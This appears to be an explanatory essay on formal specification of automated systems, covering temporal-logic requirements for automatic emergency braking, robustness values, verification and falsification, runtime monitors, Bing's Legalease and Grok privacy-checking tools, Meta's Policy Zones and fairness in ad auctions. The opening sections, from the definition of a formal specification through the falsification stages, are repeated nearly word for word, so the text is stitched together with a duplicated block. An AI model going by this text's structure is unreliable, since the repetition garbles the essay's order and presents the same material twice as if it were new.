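# Formal specification of automated systems, from advertising algorithms to self-driving vehicles

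## What a formal specification is and why people ask for one

A formal specification is a statement of what a system must do, written in a language with a defined meaning, so that anyone with a record of the system's behaviour can work out whether it met the specification. Chip designers routinely use formal specifications. For about a decade, researchers have also proposed them for automated systems that interact with the public, such as software that chooses which advertisement a person sees, software that drives a car, and software agents that run errands for a user. People mostly describe what they want from these systems in ordinary words such as "fair" or "careful", and two honest people who watch the same behaviour can disagree about whether it was careful.

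Almost nobody disputes the purpose of automatic emergency braking. A camera or radar scans the road, and if the driver fails to react to an obstacle, the car brakes by itself. It should brake in time, but an engineer who has to build the system needs a more precise requirement. The engineer needs to know whether a bump at walking pace counts as a failure, up to what speed the car must be able to stop completely, and whether the same requirements apply at night.

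In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, issued a legally binding standard for automatic emergency braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* opens with an intention, to reduce deaths and injuries from crashes in which drivers brake too weakly or not at all. The standard then sets numerical requirements, which National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises. A new car must completely avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph. It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when it detects a pedestrian. It must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

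Anyone with a test track can check a car against those numbers, but they cover only a set of staged tests, and a researcher may want a statement about every drive the car will ever make. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) built a simulated braking system with the single requirement that it always stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle ahead. If we use 10 metres as a rounder figure, the vague intention becomes "the gap is always at least 10 metres". This sentence contains a predicate, a basic test ("the gap is at least 10 metres") that is true or false at any instant. The word "always" turns the predicate into a property, a requirement on the whole drive. A full specification usually combines several properties.

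### The system, its environment and the property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) sets out the standard form of the question: does a model of the system, S, running in a model of its environment, E, satisfy a property, usually written φ (phi)? A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, a step-by-step trace of one run in which the property fails. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) writes S running in E as S || E, where the two bars mean that the system and the environment run together and act on each other.

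For the braking example, S is the camera, the image-recognition software, the controller that decides when to brake, and the car itself. E is everything else, mainly the other traffic. The answer depends heavily on E. Suppose E allows the car ahead to stop instantly. A car following at 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. If it starts 40 metres behind, no braking system can satisfy φ, so the answer is "no" whichever system is being tested. If E instead contains only cars that never slow down, even a car with worn-out brakes satisfies φ, provided it goes no faster than the others.

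Someone has to write down the environment assumptions, which are what the specification takes for granted about the world outside the system, such as how hard other cars can brake. Seshia and colleagues think the seemingly cautious choice of assuming almost nothing, and letting other cars do anything, produces too many spurious bug reports to be useful in city traffic. They also doubt that anyone can list all the variables that matter on a rush-hour street.

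The property is easy to state here, by design. Seshia writes it as G (dist(ego vehicle, env object) > Δ), where G means "always", the "ego vehicle" is the car under examination and Δ is the minimum distance. Because the formula specifies the whole vehicle, it needs only a distance and doesn't have to mention the neural network that interprets the camera's pictures. Specifying that network alone would require defining "car" or "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody knows how to do.

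### "Always", "eventually" and the size of a violation

G belongs to temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, survey its use for vehicles, aircraft and robots. Two operators do most of the work. "Always", which authors write as G or as a small square, requires a condition at every moment. "Eventually", F or a small diamond, requires it at one moment or more. (A third operator, "until", requires one condition to hold up to the moment at which another becomes true.)

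The operators combine. A very common pattern is "always, if P happens, then eventually Q happens": whenever an obstacle appears in the lane, the brakes eventually engage. As it stands this is a poor rule for a car, since brakes that engage next Tuesday satisfy it. Time bounds repair the fault. Written with a bound, F[0, 0.5] means "at some moment within the next half second", and the rule becomes:

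G ( obstacle in lane → F[0, 0.5] brakes engaged )

Most work on vehicles uses signal temporal logic, which has bounds of this kind and applies to quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed.

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. The 10-metre rule is a safety property, and a car that never leaves the garage satisfies it. Specifications therefore often combine the two kinds. For example, the "reach-avoid" form that Sogokon and colleagues describe requires a system to reach the target within time T and stay in the safe states throughout.

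Engineers would like to know how narrowly a system met or missed a requirement, which a true-or-false verdict doesn't show. Signal temporal logic therefore also assigns every formula a number, called its robustness value. For a predicate of the form "v is at least ε", *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines this value as v − ε. For "always", the value is the minimum over the interval, and for "eventually" it is the maximum. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) applies the "always" rule to electricity grids, and the same rule works for cars.

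Suppose a recorded drive has gaps of 22, 14, 7 and 12 metres at four successive moments, and the property is "the gap is always at least 10 metres". The margins are 12, 4, −3 and 2 metres. The smallest is 7 − 10 = −3, so the robustness value of the drive is −3 metres. A negative value means that the drive violated the property and a positive value means that it satisfied it, while the size gives the distance from the boundary, as *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (2026) puts the general rule. This car fell 3 metres short. (At exactly zero the sign settles nothing, and one has to go back to the predicate: a gap of exactly 10 metres is "at least 10 metres".)

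The number is useful but a little crude. A car that dips to 7 metres for a tenth of a second scores −3, and so does a car that stays at 7 metres for an hour. When two properties must both hold, the combined value is the smaller of their two values. If one is in metres and the other in metres per second, they can't be meaningfully compared until somebody chooses a scale. That choice is a judgement about which property matters more, and it is easy to overlook inside a formula.

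### What people do with a specification

The most ambitious use of a formal specification is formal verification, which means proving that a model of the system satisfies the specified property in every situation the environment assumptions allow. Wing explains in *Trustworthy AI* that a proof covers all inputs or all behaviours at once, whereas testing takes them one at a time and never finishes if the set is large or infinite. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon use such methods on hardware and software. But a proof applies only to the model, assumptions and property as written. Wing says that the person doing the verification has to take the environment assumptions and the property as correct, and may find halfway through that one of them needs changing.

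Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt by Webster and colleagues to show that the control system of an unmanned aircraft obeys the Rules of the Air, which human pilots follow. The team formalised three short passages of the roughly 15,000-word document, including one that requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right, and automatically checked a model of the aircraft against them. The result depends on the formulas matching the meaning of the English and the model matching the aircraft. If the model is inaccurate, the proof is still valid but establishes nothing about the real aircraft.

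Testing promises less and reaches further. Dreossi and colleagues state outright that for systems like their braking car one cannot expect a proof. The input includes every picture the camera might take. At 1000 by 600 pixels, with three colour channels of 256 levels each, that is 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible pictures, a number with more than four million digits. So they hunt for violations instead, a method that goes by the name of falsification, and they narrow the hunt in stages:

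1. A search program runs the simulated car with an imaginary classifier that is always right and with another that is always wrong. Comparing the results exposes the region of speeds and distances in which the classifier's answer could make a difference to safety.
2. A second program looks for pictures within that region that the real neural network gets wrong.
3. The errors go back into the full simulation, to find out whether any of them leads the car to break the distance property.

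Seshia shows two misclassifications that the method found in Inception-v3, an image-recognition network. Only one was a hazard to the car. Someone who studied the network alone would have counted two errors and had no way to rank them. I think this is the best practical argument for specifying the whole vehicle.

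## What a formal specification is and why people ask for one

A formal specification is a statement of what a system must do, written in a language with a defined meaning, so that anyone with a record of the system's behaviour can check whether the system satisfied it. Computer chip designers routinely rely on these specifications. For about a decade, researchers have also proposed them for automated systems that act among the public, such as software that chooses which advertisement a person sees, drives a car, or runs errands for a user. People mostly describe what they want from these systems in ordinary words such as "fair" or "careful", and two honest people can watch the same behaviour and disagree about whether it was careful.

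In automatic emergency braking, a camera or radar scans the road, and the car brakes by itself if the driver fails to react to an obstacle. Almost everyone agrees that the car should brake in time, but an engineer building the system needs to know what "in time" means: whether hitting an obstacle at walking pace counts as a failure, up to what speed the car must manage a full stop, and whether any of this applies at night.

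In May 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, issued a federal standard for automatic emergency braking. Its purpose clause, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, states an intention to reduce deaths and injuries from crashes in which drivers brake too weakly or not at all. The requirements, which National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* summarises, are given as numbers. A new car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead of it in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph. It must brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when it detects a pedestrian. It must also detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

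Anyone with a test track can check a car against those numbers, but they cover only a set of staged tests, and a researcher may want a statement about every drive the car will ever make. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) models a braking system and considers the requirement that the distance to an obstacle ahead is always larger than 5 metres. If we use 10 metres as a round number, the vague intention becomes "the gap is always at least 10 metres". That sentence contains a predicate, a basic test ("the gap is at least 10 metres") that is true or false at any instant. The word "always" turns the predicate into a property, a requirement on the drive as a whole. A full specification usually combines several properties.

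### The system, its environment and the property

The standard question, set out in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017), is whether a model of the system, S, satisfies a property, usually written φ (phi), when it runs in a model of its environment, E. If the answer is no, it normally comes with a counterexample, which is a step-by-step trace of one run in which the property fails. *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) writes the system and environment as S || E, where the two bars mean that they run together and act on each other.

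For the braking example, S is the camera, the image-recognition software, the controller that decides when to brake, and the car itself. E is everything else, chiefly the other traffic. The answer depends heavily on E. Suppose E allows the car ahead to stop instantly. A follower that travels at 30 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop, not counting reaction time. If it starts 40 metres behind, no braking system can satisfy φ, so the answer "no" doesn't help us judge the particular system being tested. If E instead contains only cars that never slow down, even a car with worn-out brakes satisfies φ, provided it goes no faster than the others.

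Somebody has to write down the environment assumptions, meaning what the specification takes for granted about the world outside the system, such as how hard other cars can brake. Seshia and colleagues think the cautious-looking choice of assuming almost nothing, and letting the other cars do anything, fails for city traffic because it yields too many spurious bug reports to be useful. They also doubt that anyone can list all the variables that matter in a rush-hour street.

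The property is the easy part here by design. Seshia writes it as G (dist(ego vehicle, env object) > Δ), where G means "always", the "ego vehicle" is the car under examination and Δ is the minimum distance. Because the formula specifies the whole vehicle, it needs only a distance and doesn't mention the neural network that interprets the camera's pictures. A specification of that network alone would need a definition of "car" or "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody knows how to write.

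### "Always", "eventually" and the size of a violation

G belongs to temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, survey its use for vehicles, aircraft and robots. Two operators do most of the work. "Always", which authors write as G or as a small square, requires a condition at every moment. "Eventually", F or a small diamond, requires it at one moment or more. (Another operator, "until", requires one condition to hold up to the moment at which another becomes true.)

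The operators combine. A very common pattern is "always, if P happens, then eventually Q happens": whenever an obstacle appears in the lane, the brakes eventually engage. As it stands this is a poor rule for a car, since brakes that engage next Tuesday satisfy it. Time bounds repair the fault. F[0, 0.5] means "at some moment within the next half second", and the rule becomes:

G ( obstacle in lane → F[0, 0.5] brakes engaged )

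Signal temporal logic, which Dreossi and colleagues use for their car, has bounds of this kind and applies to quantities that vary continuously, such as distance and speed.

Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. The 10-metre rule is a safety property, and a car that never leaves the garage satisfies it. Specifications therefore often combine the two. For example, the "reach-avoid" form that Sogokon and colleagues describe requires a system to reach the target within time T and stay in the safe states throughout.

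Engineers would like to know how close a system came to meeting or violating its specification, which a true-or-false verdict leaves out. Signal temporal logic therefore has a second reading that gives every formula a number, called its robustness value. The calculation starts with the predicates. A test of the form "v is at least ε" has the value v − ε, as defined in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026). "Always" takes the minimum value over the interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum. *Logic-based Resilience Computation of Power Systems Against Frequency Requirements* (2025) applies the rule for "always" to electricity grids, and the same rule works for cars.

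Suppose a recorded drive has gaps of 22, 14, 7 and 12 metres at four successive moments, and the property is "the gap is always at least 10 metres". The margins are 12, 4, −3 and 2 metres. The smallest is 7 − 10 = −3, so the robustness value of the drive is −3 metres. Under the general rule in *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (2026), a negative value means violation, a positive value means satisfaction, and the size gives the distance from the boundary. This car fell 3 metres short. (At exactly zero the sign settles nothing, and one has to go back to the predicate: a gap of exactly 10 metres is "at least 10 metres".)

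The number is useful but a little crude. A car that drops to 7 metres for a tenth of a second scores −3, and so does a car that stays at 7 metres for an hour. When two properties must both hold, the combined value is the smaller of their two margins. If one margin is in metres and the other in metres per second, comparing them has no physical meaning until someone chooses a scale. That choice is a judgement about which property matters more, and it is easy to overlook inside a formula.

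### What people do with a specification

The most ambitious use of a formal specification is formal verification, which means proving that a model of the system satisfies the property in every situation that the environment assumptions allow. Wing explains in *Trustworthy AI* that a proof covers all inputs or all behaviours at once, whereas testing checks them one at a time and never finishes if the set is large or infinite. Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon use such methods on hardware and software. But a proof applies only to the model, the assumptions and the property as written. Wing states that whoever does the verification has to take the environment assumptions and the property as correct, and may find while doing it that one of them needs changing.

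Sogokon and colleagues describe how Webster and colleagues set out to show that the control system of an unmanned aircraft obeys the Rules of the Air, which human pilots follow. The rules run to some 15,000 words. The team formalised three short passages, including one that requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right, and automatically checked a model of the unmanned aircraft against them. The result depends on the formulas matching what the English means and on the model matching the aircraft. If the model is inaccurate, the proof can still be valid, but it establishes nothing about the real aircraft.

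Testing promises less and reaches further. Dreossi and colleagues state outright that for systems like their braking car one cannot expect a proof. The input includes every picture the camera might take. At 1000 by 600 pixels, with three colour channels of 256 levels each, that is 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible pictures, a number with more than four million digits. So they hunt for violations instead, which specialists call falsification, and they narrow the hunt in stages:

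1. A search program runs the simulated car with an imaginary classifier that is always right and with another that is always wrong. Comparing the results exposes the conditions under which the classifier's answer could make a difference to safety.
2. A separate program looks, within those conditions, for pictures that the real neural network gets wrong.
3. The errors go back into the full simulation, to find out whether any of them leads the car to break the distance property.

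Seshia shows two misclassifications that the method found in Inception-v3, a well-known image-recognition network. One was of no concern for the car, but the other was a real hazard. Someone who studied the network alone would have counted two errors with no way to rank them. A violation found this way is conclusive, at least about the simulated car. If the search finds none, the car may still violate the specification. Seshia and colleagues acknowledge that tests raise assurance without proving correctness, and how much they raise it depends on how cleverly the search was done.

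A runtime monitor is a program that checks a property while the system operates. It needs no model of the car because it observes the car itself. Its verdict applies only to the current drive and depends on the sensors, so a monitor that relies on a camera will miss any cyclist the camera misses. What it can report also depends on the property. If the property must always hold, the monitor can report a violation immediately but can't confirm success until the drive ends. If something must eventually happen, such as the brakes engaging, and there is no time limit, the monitor can confirm success as soon as it happens but can never report failure, because it could still happen later. With a time limit, the monitor can confirm success for the first kind of property, or report failure for the second, at the deadline.

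Seshia and colleagues propose monitoring the environment too. For a vehicle that must keep a minimum distance, they suggest finding assumptions about the surrounding traffic that are strong enough to guarantee the distance and simple enough for the car to check as it drives. When an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but the car can at least show the driver why. They report that this is feasible in simple cases.

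Engineers can also give the property to a program that constructs a controller to satisfy it, a method computer scientists call synthesis. The guarantee has the same form as a proof and depends on E in the same way, and a gap in E shows up quickly. Suppose a warehouse robot must never touch a wall. Unless someone writes down that walls stay put, which is obvious to a person, the program has to allow for walls that move and hit the robot, and it reports that no controller can succeed. In 2017, Seshia and colleagues listed this kind of construction as an open challenge for systems with components that learn from data.

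### An exact objective can still lack a rule

Many automated systems already use precise mathematics, so one might ask what a specification adds. For example, an advertising platform may rank advertisements by the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted click rate. This is a precisely defined objective, the quantity a system is built to maximise.

Suppose a landlord advertising a flat bids $2 a click and a shoe shop bids $1. The software predicts that Anna will click on the flat with probability 1.5% and on the shoes with probability 1.8%. Showing her the flat is worth 3 cents to the platform and showing her the shoes is worth 1.8 cents, so she sees the flat. Ben's predicted click rate on the flat is 0.8%, which makes it worth only 1.6 cents, so he sees the shoes. If Ben's predicted rate is low because people of his age or ethnic group have clicked less often in the past, then over a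 few million such decisions the whole group may hardly ever see housing advertisements. The system has maximised its objective at every step, but the objective contains no rule about who must not be excluded, and we need such a rule to judge whether the system did anything wrong.

Adding the rule to the objective as a penalty does not guarantee that the system will follow it. Suppose the platform subtracts 1 cent whenever it shows the flat to someone from a group that already sees too many housing advertisements. Showing Anna the flat is now worth 2 cents, which is still more than showing her the shoes. An advertiser can therefore still cause exclusion by bidding enough to outweigh the penalty. If the rule is instead stated as a property, a system that breaks it has violated the specification, however high the bid.

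Seshia says that people in machine learning think in costs and rewards, which suit optimisation, while people in formal methods think in true-or-false statements, which are easier to combine and fit their tools. Robustness values are one attempt to connect the two styles, since an engineer can both maximise the number and tell from its sign whether the rule held.

### The case for precision

Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) write in *Autonomics* that any engineering process requires the ability to describe the hoped-for outcome. This sounds obvious, and the more interesting claims are about what goes wrong without that ability.

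One reason people ask for a formal specification is that nobody can find a fault in a system that has no stated job. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024), which is about software built on language models, makes the comparison with a car mechanic, who can diagnose a fault because detailed descriptions exist of how each part should work. The paper also separates a description of the task from a description of how to check the result, and notes that in the best cases the two coincide. For example, anyone given the problem "solve x³ − x = 0" can check an answer by putting it back into the equation. Similarly, a temporal-logic formula both states a requirement and defines how to check a drive against it, and a counterexample shows the developer when the drive went wrong.

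Another reason given for formal specification is that it lets a regulator and a developer share one reading of a rule. Sogokon and colleagues observe that the rules of the road were written by people for people. In a driving test, the examiner interprets the Highway Code and watches for breaches of it. Replacing "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout the Code would leave the text just as ambiguous, but with no examiner to interpret it. Someone at the manufacturer will decide in code what "reasonable care" means, whether or not a regulator ever sees the decision, and a formal specification at least records it.

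The advocates also want outsiders to be able to test a company's claims, and the American braking standard offers some evidence that a formal specification helps. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited its own preliminary tests, in which 2025 models struggled at high speeds and in low light. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* quotes the head of NHTSA as also saying that almost every new light vehicle already has automatic emergency braking as standard. The agency could measure the shortfall because the requirement specified 62 mph and darkness, whereas the industry could have claimed to have met a requirement to "brake in time". But measuring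 the shortfall could not make anyone close it, and the agency responded by proposing more time.

The general argument for formal specification may not extend to every automated system, because the method has its best record with chips, device drivers and other systems that have a clear boundary with their environment. Wing, who firmly supports the approach, concedes that people can verify only what they can formalise, and that some properties they want from these systems, such as transparency, may never be formalised.

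### Exactly the wrong rule

The main worry about formal specification is that a rule can be precise and still be wrong. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a policy brief from Georgetown University, compares the problem to that of King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for.

The 10-metre rule fails in ordinary traffic. Cars queuing at a red light violate it, and so does a car that is not at fault when another driver cuts in 7 metres ahead. A vehicle that brakes hard for no reason can still satisfy the rule, even though it endangers whoever is behind. Land Line reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in 2023 after 18 complaints of Freightliner trucks braking with no obstacle on the road, in some instances to a complete stop in a live lane.

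Adding properties to a specification helps up to a point, but each addition is another chance to leave something out or get it wrong. Harel and colleagues imagine an employer who replaces a cleaner with a robot and has to say what cleaning is. The specification could list where to sweep, which kinds of dirt to remove, or how the floor should look afterwards. In each case, someone still has to add that the robot may unplug a lamp that is in the way, and decide how much risk of breaking things is acceptable.

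Regulators also make mistakes in precise rules. In November 2024, while answering petitions against the braking standard, NHTSA corrected an error in its test scenario for a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). A fair argument for precision is that people can find and fix an exact mistake, as happened here within about six months. But this assumes that someone outside the organization that wrote the rule can read it and has a reason to look. We need cases to see how often this is true, and an early one from advertising is the set of rules that Microsoft wrote for its search engine, Bing, on the use of personal data.

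## Bing's rules for using personal data in advertising

A company in the United States has to disclose what it does with personal data, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise it for breaking its own privacy policy. In the early 2010s, large companies mostly checked their compliance through meetings. Lawyers wrote the policy, "privacy champions" in each product group interpreted it, developers wrote the code, and auditors asked from time to time whether the code still did what had been agreed. *Bootstrapping Privacy Compliance in Big Data Systems* (Sen, Guha and colleagues, 2014) reports that a single step could take weeks, partly because people had to find out whom to ask. The paper describes two tools that replaced much of this process at Bing. Legalease is a language for writing privacy rules, and Grok is a program that works out what data each piece of Bing's code handles.

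Their running example, which they made up as an illustration, is the promise "full IP address will not be used for advertising". An IP address is the number that identifies a connection to the internet, such as 203.0.113.77. If the software that auctions advertising space uses the full address to guess where a person is and adjusts the bids accordingly, it breaks the promise. A privacy champion might tell the developers to drop the last of the four parts and keep 203.0.113, which still locates the person fairly well. If the team that hunts for advertising abuse later asks for the full address, the promise needs an exception.

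### The promise as a rule

Legalease has two kinds of clause, ALLOW and DENY, and each can carry exceptions of the opposite kind. The promise becomes:

```
DENY DataType IPAddress
     UseForPurpose Advertising
EXCEPT
     ALLOW DataType IPAddress:Truncated
```

DataType and UseForPurpose are attributes, the features of a program or file that a rule can refer to. DataType is the kind of information that reaches the program, and UseForPurpose is what the program is for. Bing's version of the language also has InStore, for where the data is stored, and AccessByRole, for who is using it. A clause that omits an attribute applies whatever that attribute's value is. Replacing "UseForPurpose Advertising" with "InStore AdsData" turns the rule above into a ban on storing full addresses with advertising data.

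The values come from hierarchies in which one item can belong to several categories. An IP address counts as both a unique identifier and a kind of location, so a rule about location data also covers it. A data type can also carry a state, such as "truncated", "encrypted" or "expired". Legalease can express time only in a limited way, through these states. It has no "always" or "eventually" because Sen and colleagues designed it for lawyers and privacy staff with no training in temporal logic.

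The checker starts with the outermost clause and works inwards through the exceptions. A DENY clause forbids any program whose labels overlap with it, unless one of its exceptions permits the program. An ALLOW clause permits a program only if the program's labels fall wholly within the clause and none of its exceptions forbids the program. An advertising program that reads only truncated addresses passes, but one that reads full addresses fails because a full address doesn't fall within "truncated". The rule doesn't cover programs that rank search results, so it doesn't stop them from using full addresses.

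When two clauses conflict, the more deeply nested one wins. One of the paper's examples bars everyone from using IP addresses, makes an exception for the abuse team, and then excludes interns from that exception, so an intern on the abuse team is denied. Sen and colleagues prove that every program gets exactly one verdict from any policy, and that loosening a clause never forbids something the policy used to allow. An exception changes only the clause around it, which helps in a company where different teams own different paragraphs of the policy. According to the *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (2016), the nesting draws partly on earlier work on formalising the privacy rule in HIPAA, the American health-records law.

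The abuse team's request becomes a second exception, with an exception of its own to stop the team from combining addresses with account information:

```
ALLOW DataType IPAddress
      UseForPurpose AbuseDetect
EXCEPT
      DENY DataType IPAddress, AccountInfo
```

The outermost clause covers only advertising. If the company's hierarchy of purposes treats abuse detection as separate from advertising, neither that clause nor the ban on combining the data applies to the abuse team. The English version reads the same either way. Legalease's tools can check for exceptions that have no effect, but somebody still has to decide which hierarchy was meant.

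Bing's actual policy, as of October 2013, had about a dozen clauses. Two of them expressed the promise that the advertising systems do not hold or use information that directly identifies a person, such as a name or email address. The policy began with ALLOW and listed prohibitions as exceptions, so it permitted any use it did not forbid.

### How Grok labels data

The rules can't be applied without knowing which of Bing's more than a hundred million columns and other data fields contain IP addresses, and developers name these fields however they like. Asking thousands of developers to label everything was impractical. Grok therefore begins with the logs of Bing's computing cluster, which record every job, the files it read and wrote, and the person who ran it. It uses them to build a graph of how data moves between files, programs and people. Grok assigns storage and role labels from the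 logs with high confidence, but it infers a job's purpose from the team of the person who ran it and marks that label as low confidence.

Grok identifies data types from column and variable names. One person spent a week reviewing about 150,000 names and writing patterns for them, such as that a name containing "email" probably means an email address. Some patterns matched the wrong columns. The column emailResponseRate held a decimal number, and entityEmail held email addresses, but they belonged to businesses listed on public web pages. The finished configuration therefore included about 2,500 names that Grok must not match.

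Grok then analyses the code to see which columns feed which, and copies the labels from each column to those that depend on it. In one of the paper's examples, a job reads a column called ClientIP from a file of advertisement clicks, picks out the rows that look fraudulent, runs their addresses through a function called Encrypt and saves the result. Grok labels the input as an IP address. It labels the output as an encrypted IP address because of the function's name, again with low confidence. The data that the job uses to pick out the rows also counts as an input, since it affects the output.

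The checker applies the policy to every point in this graph. If a program has the labels "IP address" and "advertising", the rule above denies it, and the checker adds it to a list of possible violations for people to investigate. Cases with the most reliable labels come first. The program can keep running in the meantime.

This amounts to a search for paths by which forbidden data could reach a program. The search is cautious, so it may give a warning even when the data doesn't affect the result. In a general-purpose language such as C or Java, so many parts of a program would be connected that there would be too many warnings to manage. Bing's data jobs used Scope, a restricted language in which each step takes in tables and produces a table, with no hidden data flow between steps.

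### What Microsoft measured

On an average day Grok processed more than 77,000 jobs, containing 1.1 million unique lines of code, 21% of which changed from one day to the next. The jobs worked on tables stored in 32 million files. Building the graph took 20 minutes. Labelling four weeks of activity and checking it against the policy took another 10 minutes, so the privacy staff could test a proposed policy change the same day. Five people set up the system.

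The labels were the weak point. To improve them with little effort, Sen and colleagues found the pieces of code whose columns fed the largest parts of the graph and asked the developers of that code what the columns held. Twelve teams checked about 18 points each. Once these roughly 200 answers had spread along the arrows, 60% of the graph, or about 28 million points a day, had data-type labels that the researchers counted as accurate. The other 40% had no data-type label that anyone could vouch for. The purpose labels, on which any rule about advertising depends, were still guesses from the organisation chart.

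To find out whether the intended users could write Legalease, the researchers surveyed 12 Microsoft employees, mostly privacy champions, who rated their own coding experience at 2.25 out of 5 on average. The participants spent an average of 2.4 minutes reading one page of instructions and 14.3 minutes translating nine policy clauses of increasing difficulty. Their answers scored 4.65 out of 5 for correctness, and the majority got every clause right.

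The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The participants were volunteers from a company mailing list, and the survey gave them the attribute values to choose from for each clause. The survey did not compare Legalease with another language, and it tested only writing, although people also make mistakes when reading formal rules.

Sen and colleagues don't report how many violations the checker found, or how many of the flagged programs were real violations. They acknowledge that they couldn't characterise what it missed, since nobody had a correct set of labels to compare with. If a column of IP addresses has an uninformative name and no labelled column feeds it, a program can use it for advertising without being flagged. A developer could also deliberately mislead Grok with a false annotation or an odd name.

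### Blocking the flow, and simpler rules

According to *Data Capsule* (2019), Grok works perfectly in systems like Bing's but doesn't adapt to others. A large company runs many other systems, and Meta, which owns Facebook, has described how it handles the same problem across web servers, data warehouses and AI training. Meta (2024) reports that it had tried tracing data flows and auditing the datasets they reached, much as Bing did, but the auditing became too much work as the requirements spread across dozens of systems.

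Its replacement, Policy Zones, is a runtime monitor that can also block any data flow the rules don't permit. Engineers first run a new rule in a mode that only records violations, so they can fix the code before blocking begins.

In an example from Meta (2025), records about messages, such as delivery times, carry the label MESSAGING_DATA. A query uses these records to count how many messages each user sent and writes the totals to a new table, which must carry the same label. If the label is missing, the engineer sees an error and some suggested repairs. A spam filter trained on the records also inherits the label. A central configuration lists the purposes for which anyone may use labelled data. Meta reports that the system analyses tens of millions of data flows a day. It can't yet follow data through some code written outside the standard query language, and Meta keeps that data physically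 separate for now.

Meta began with a rule language that could express most of the subtleties of a policy, but abandoned it because engineers found it very hard to understand why a flow had been blocked. It now uses labels with no hierarchy. This casts some doubt on nested exceptions, the main attraction of Legalease, but the two languages had different readers. Bing's privacy staff wrote the rules themselves, whereas Meta's engineers saw them in error messages while doing other work.

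Meta still allows exceptions, but handles them through "reclassification", a separate process in which data can lose its label after an approved transformation or an expert review. Someone who read only the labels would therefore see a simple policy and miss its exceptions.

Labelling data is still the hard part. Meta (2025) found that scanning data and matching patterns could mistake a 64-bit number for either a time or a user's identity, and turned to having developers annotate data in the code. Bing was trying this on a small scale in 2014. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) describes a field called "age" that actually showed how long a temporary copy of some data may be kept. Fixed rules now settle about 85% of labelling requests. A language model handles the rest, using roughly 400 times as much computing, and people review any new rule that could weaken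 protection.

Meta warns that a wrong label carries through to every later check, and that labelling more data does not guarantee labelling it correctly. In one case, a broad new rule increased the share of data labelled automatically but missed more of a sensitive category in a trial run, and engineers narrowed it before it took effect. Meta publishes no overall error rate, and all of these accounts come from the company.

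Even perfect data labels wouldn't show a program's purpose. *A Typestate Approach to Purpose-aware Programming* (2026) points out that tracking where data goes can't distinguish two flows that serve different purposes. Sen and colleagues assume that the purpose labels are right. Similarly, Grok doesn't check that a function called Encrypt actually encrypts the data. *Picachv* (2025) instead defines policies by the operations data must undergo before release. For example, one health-research platform requires researchers to aggregate patients into groups of at least 20.

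### Keeping a promise that may not be worth much

The paper prints Bing's 2013 rules beside the English text, so anyone can read and criticise them. Outsiders had to take Microsoft's word that it followed them, because only Microsoft had the code and logs needed to check.

The IP address promise deserves some criticism because a program that obeys it can still narrow a person down to one of 256 addresses. Truncation removes only the last part of the address, which has 256 possible values. Sen and colleagues chose truncation for their example because it barely affects the accuracy of the location estimate, so the auction can still adjust its bids by location. Advertisers can therefore benefit from knowing where a person is, even if she took the promise to rule that out, and the list would never show this as a violation.

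Location can in turn suggest a person's income or ethnicity. Sen and colleagues concede that Grok can't detect sensitive facts inferred from permitted data unless someone has labelled them, and suggest grouping data types that people could reasonably infer from one another. That would help with inferences that someone anticipated. But Bing's rules govern only how its programs store, use and share data. They don't restrict who sees an advertisement, so an auction could comply with every clause and still show advertisements for well-paid jobs almost entirely to men.

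## Ad auctions that must treat similar people similarly

When someone opens a web page, the platform usually auctions the advertising space while the page loads. Advertisers bid for that particular viewer, and in the basic form of the auction the highest bidder's ad appears. Suppose employers A and B are each advertising a job, B's job pays twice as much as A's, and Alice and Bob are about equally qualified for both. Because of small differences in their profiles, A bids 1.05 cents for Alice and 1.00 for Bob, while B bids 1.00 for Alice and 1.05 for Bob. Each employer treats the two similarly, but Alice sees only the ad for the lower-paying job and Bob sees only the ad for the higher-paying one.

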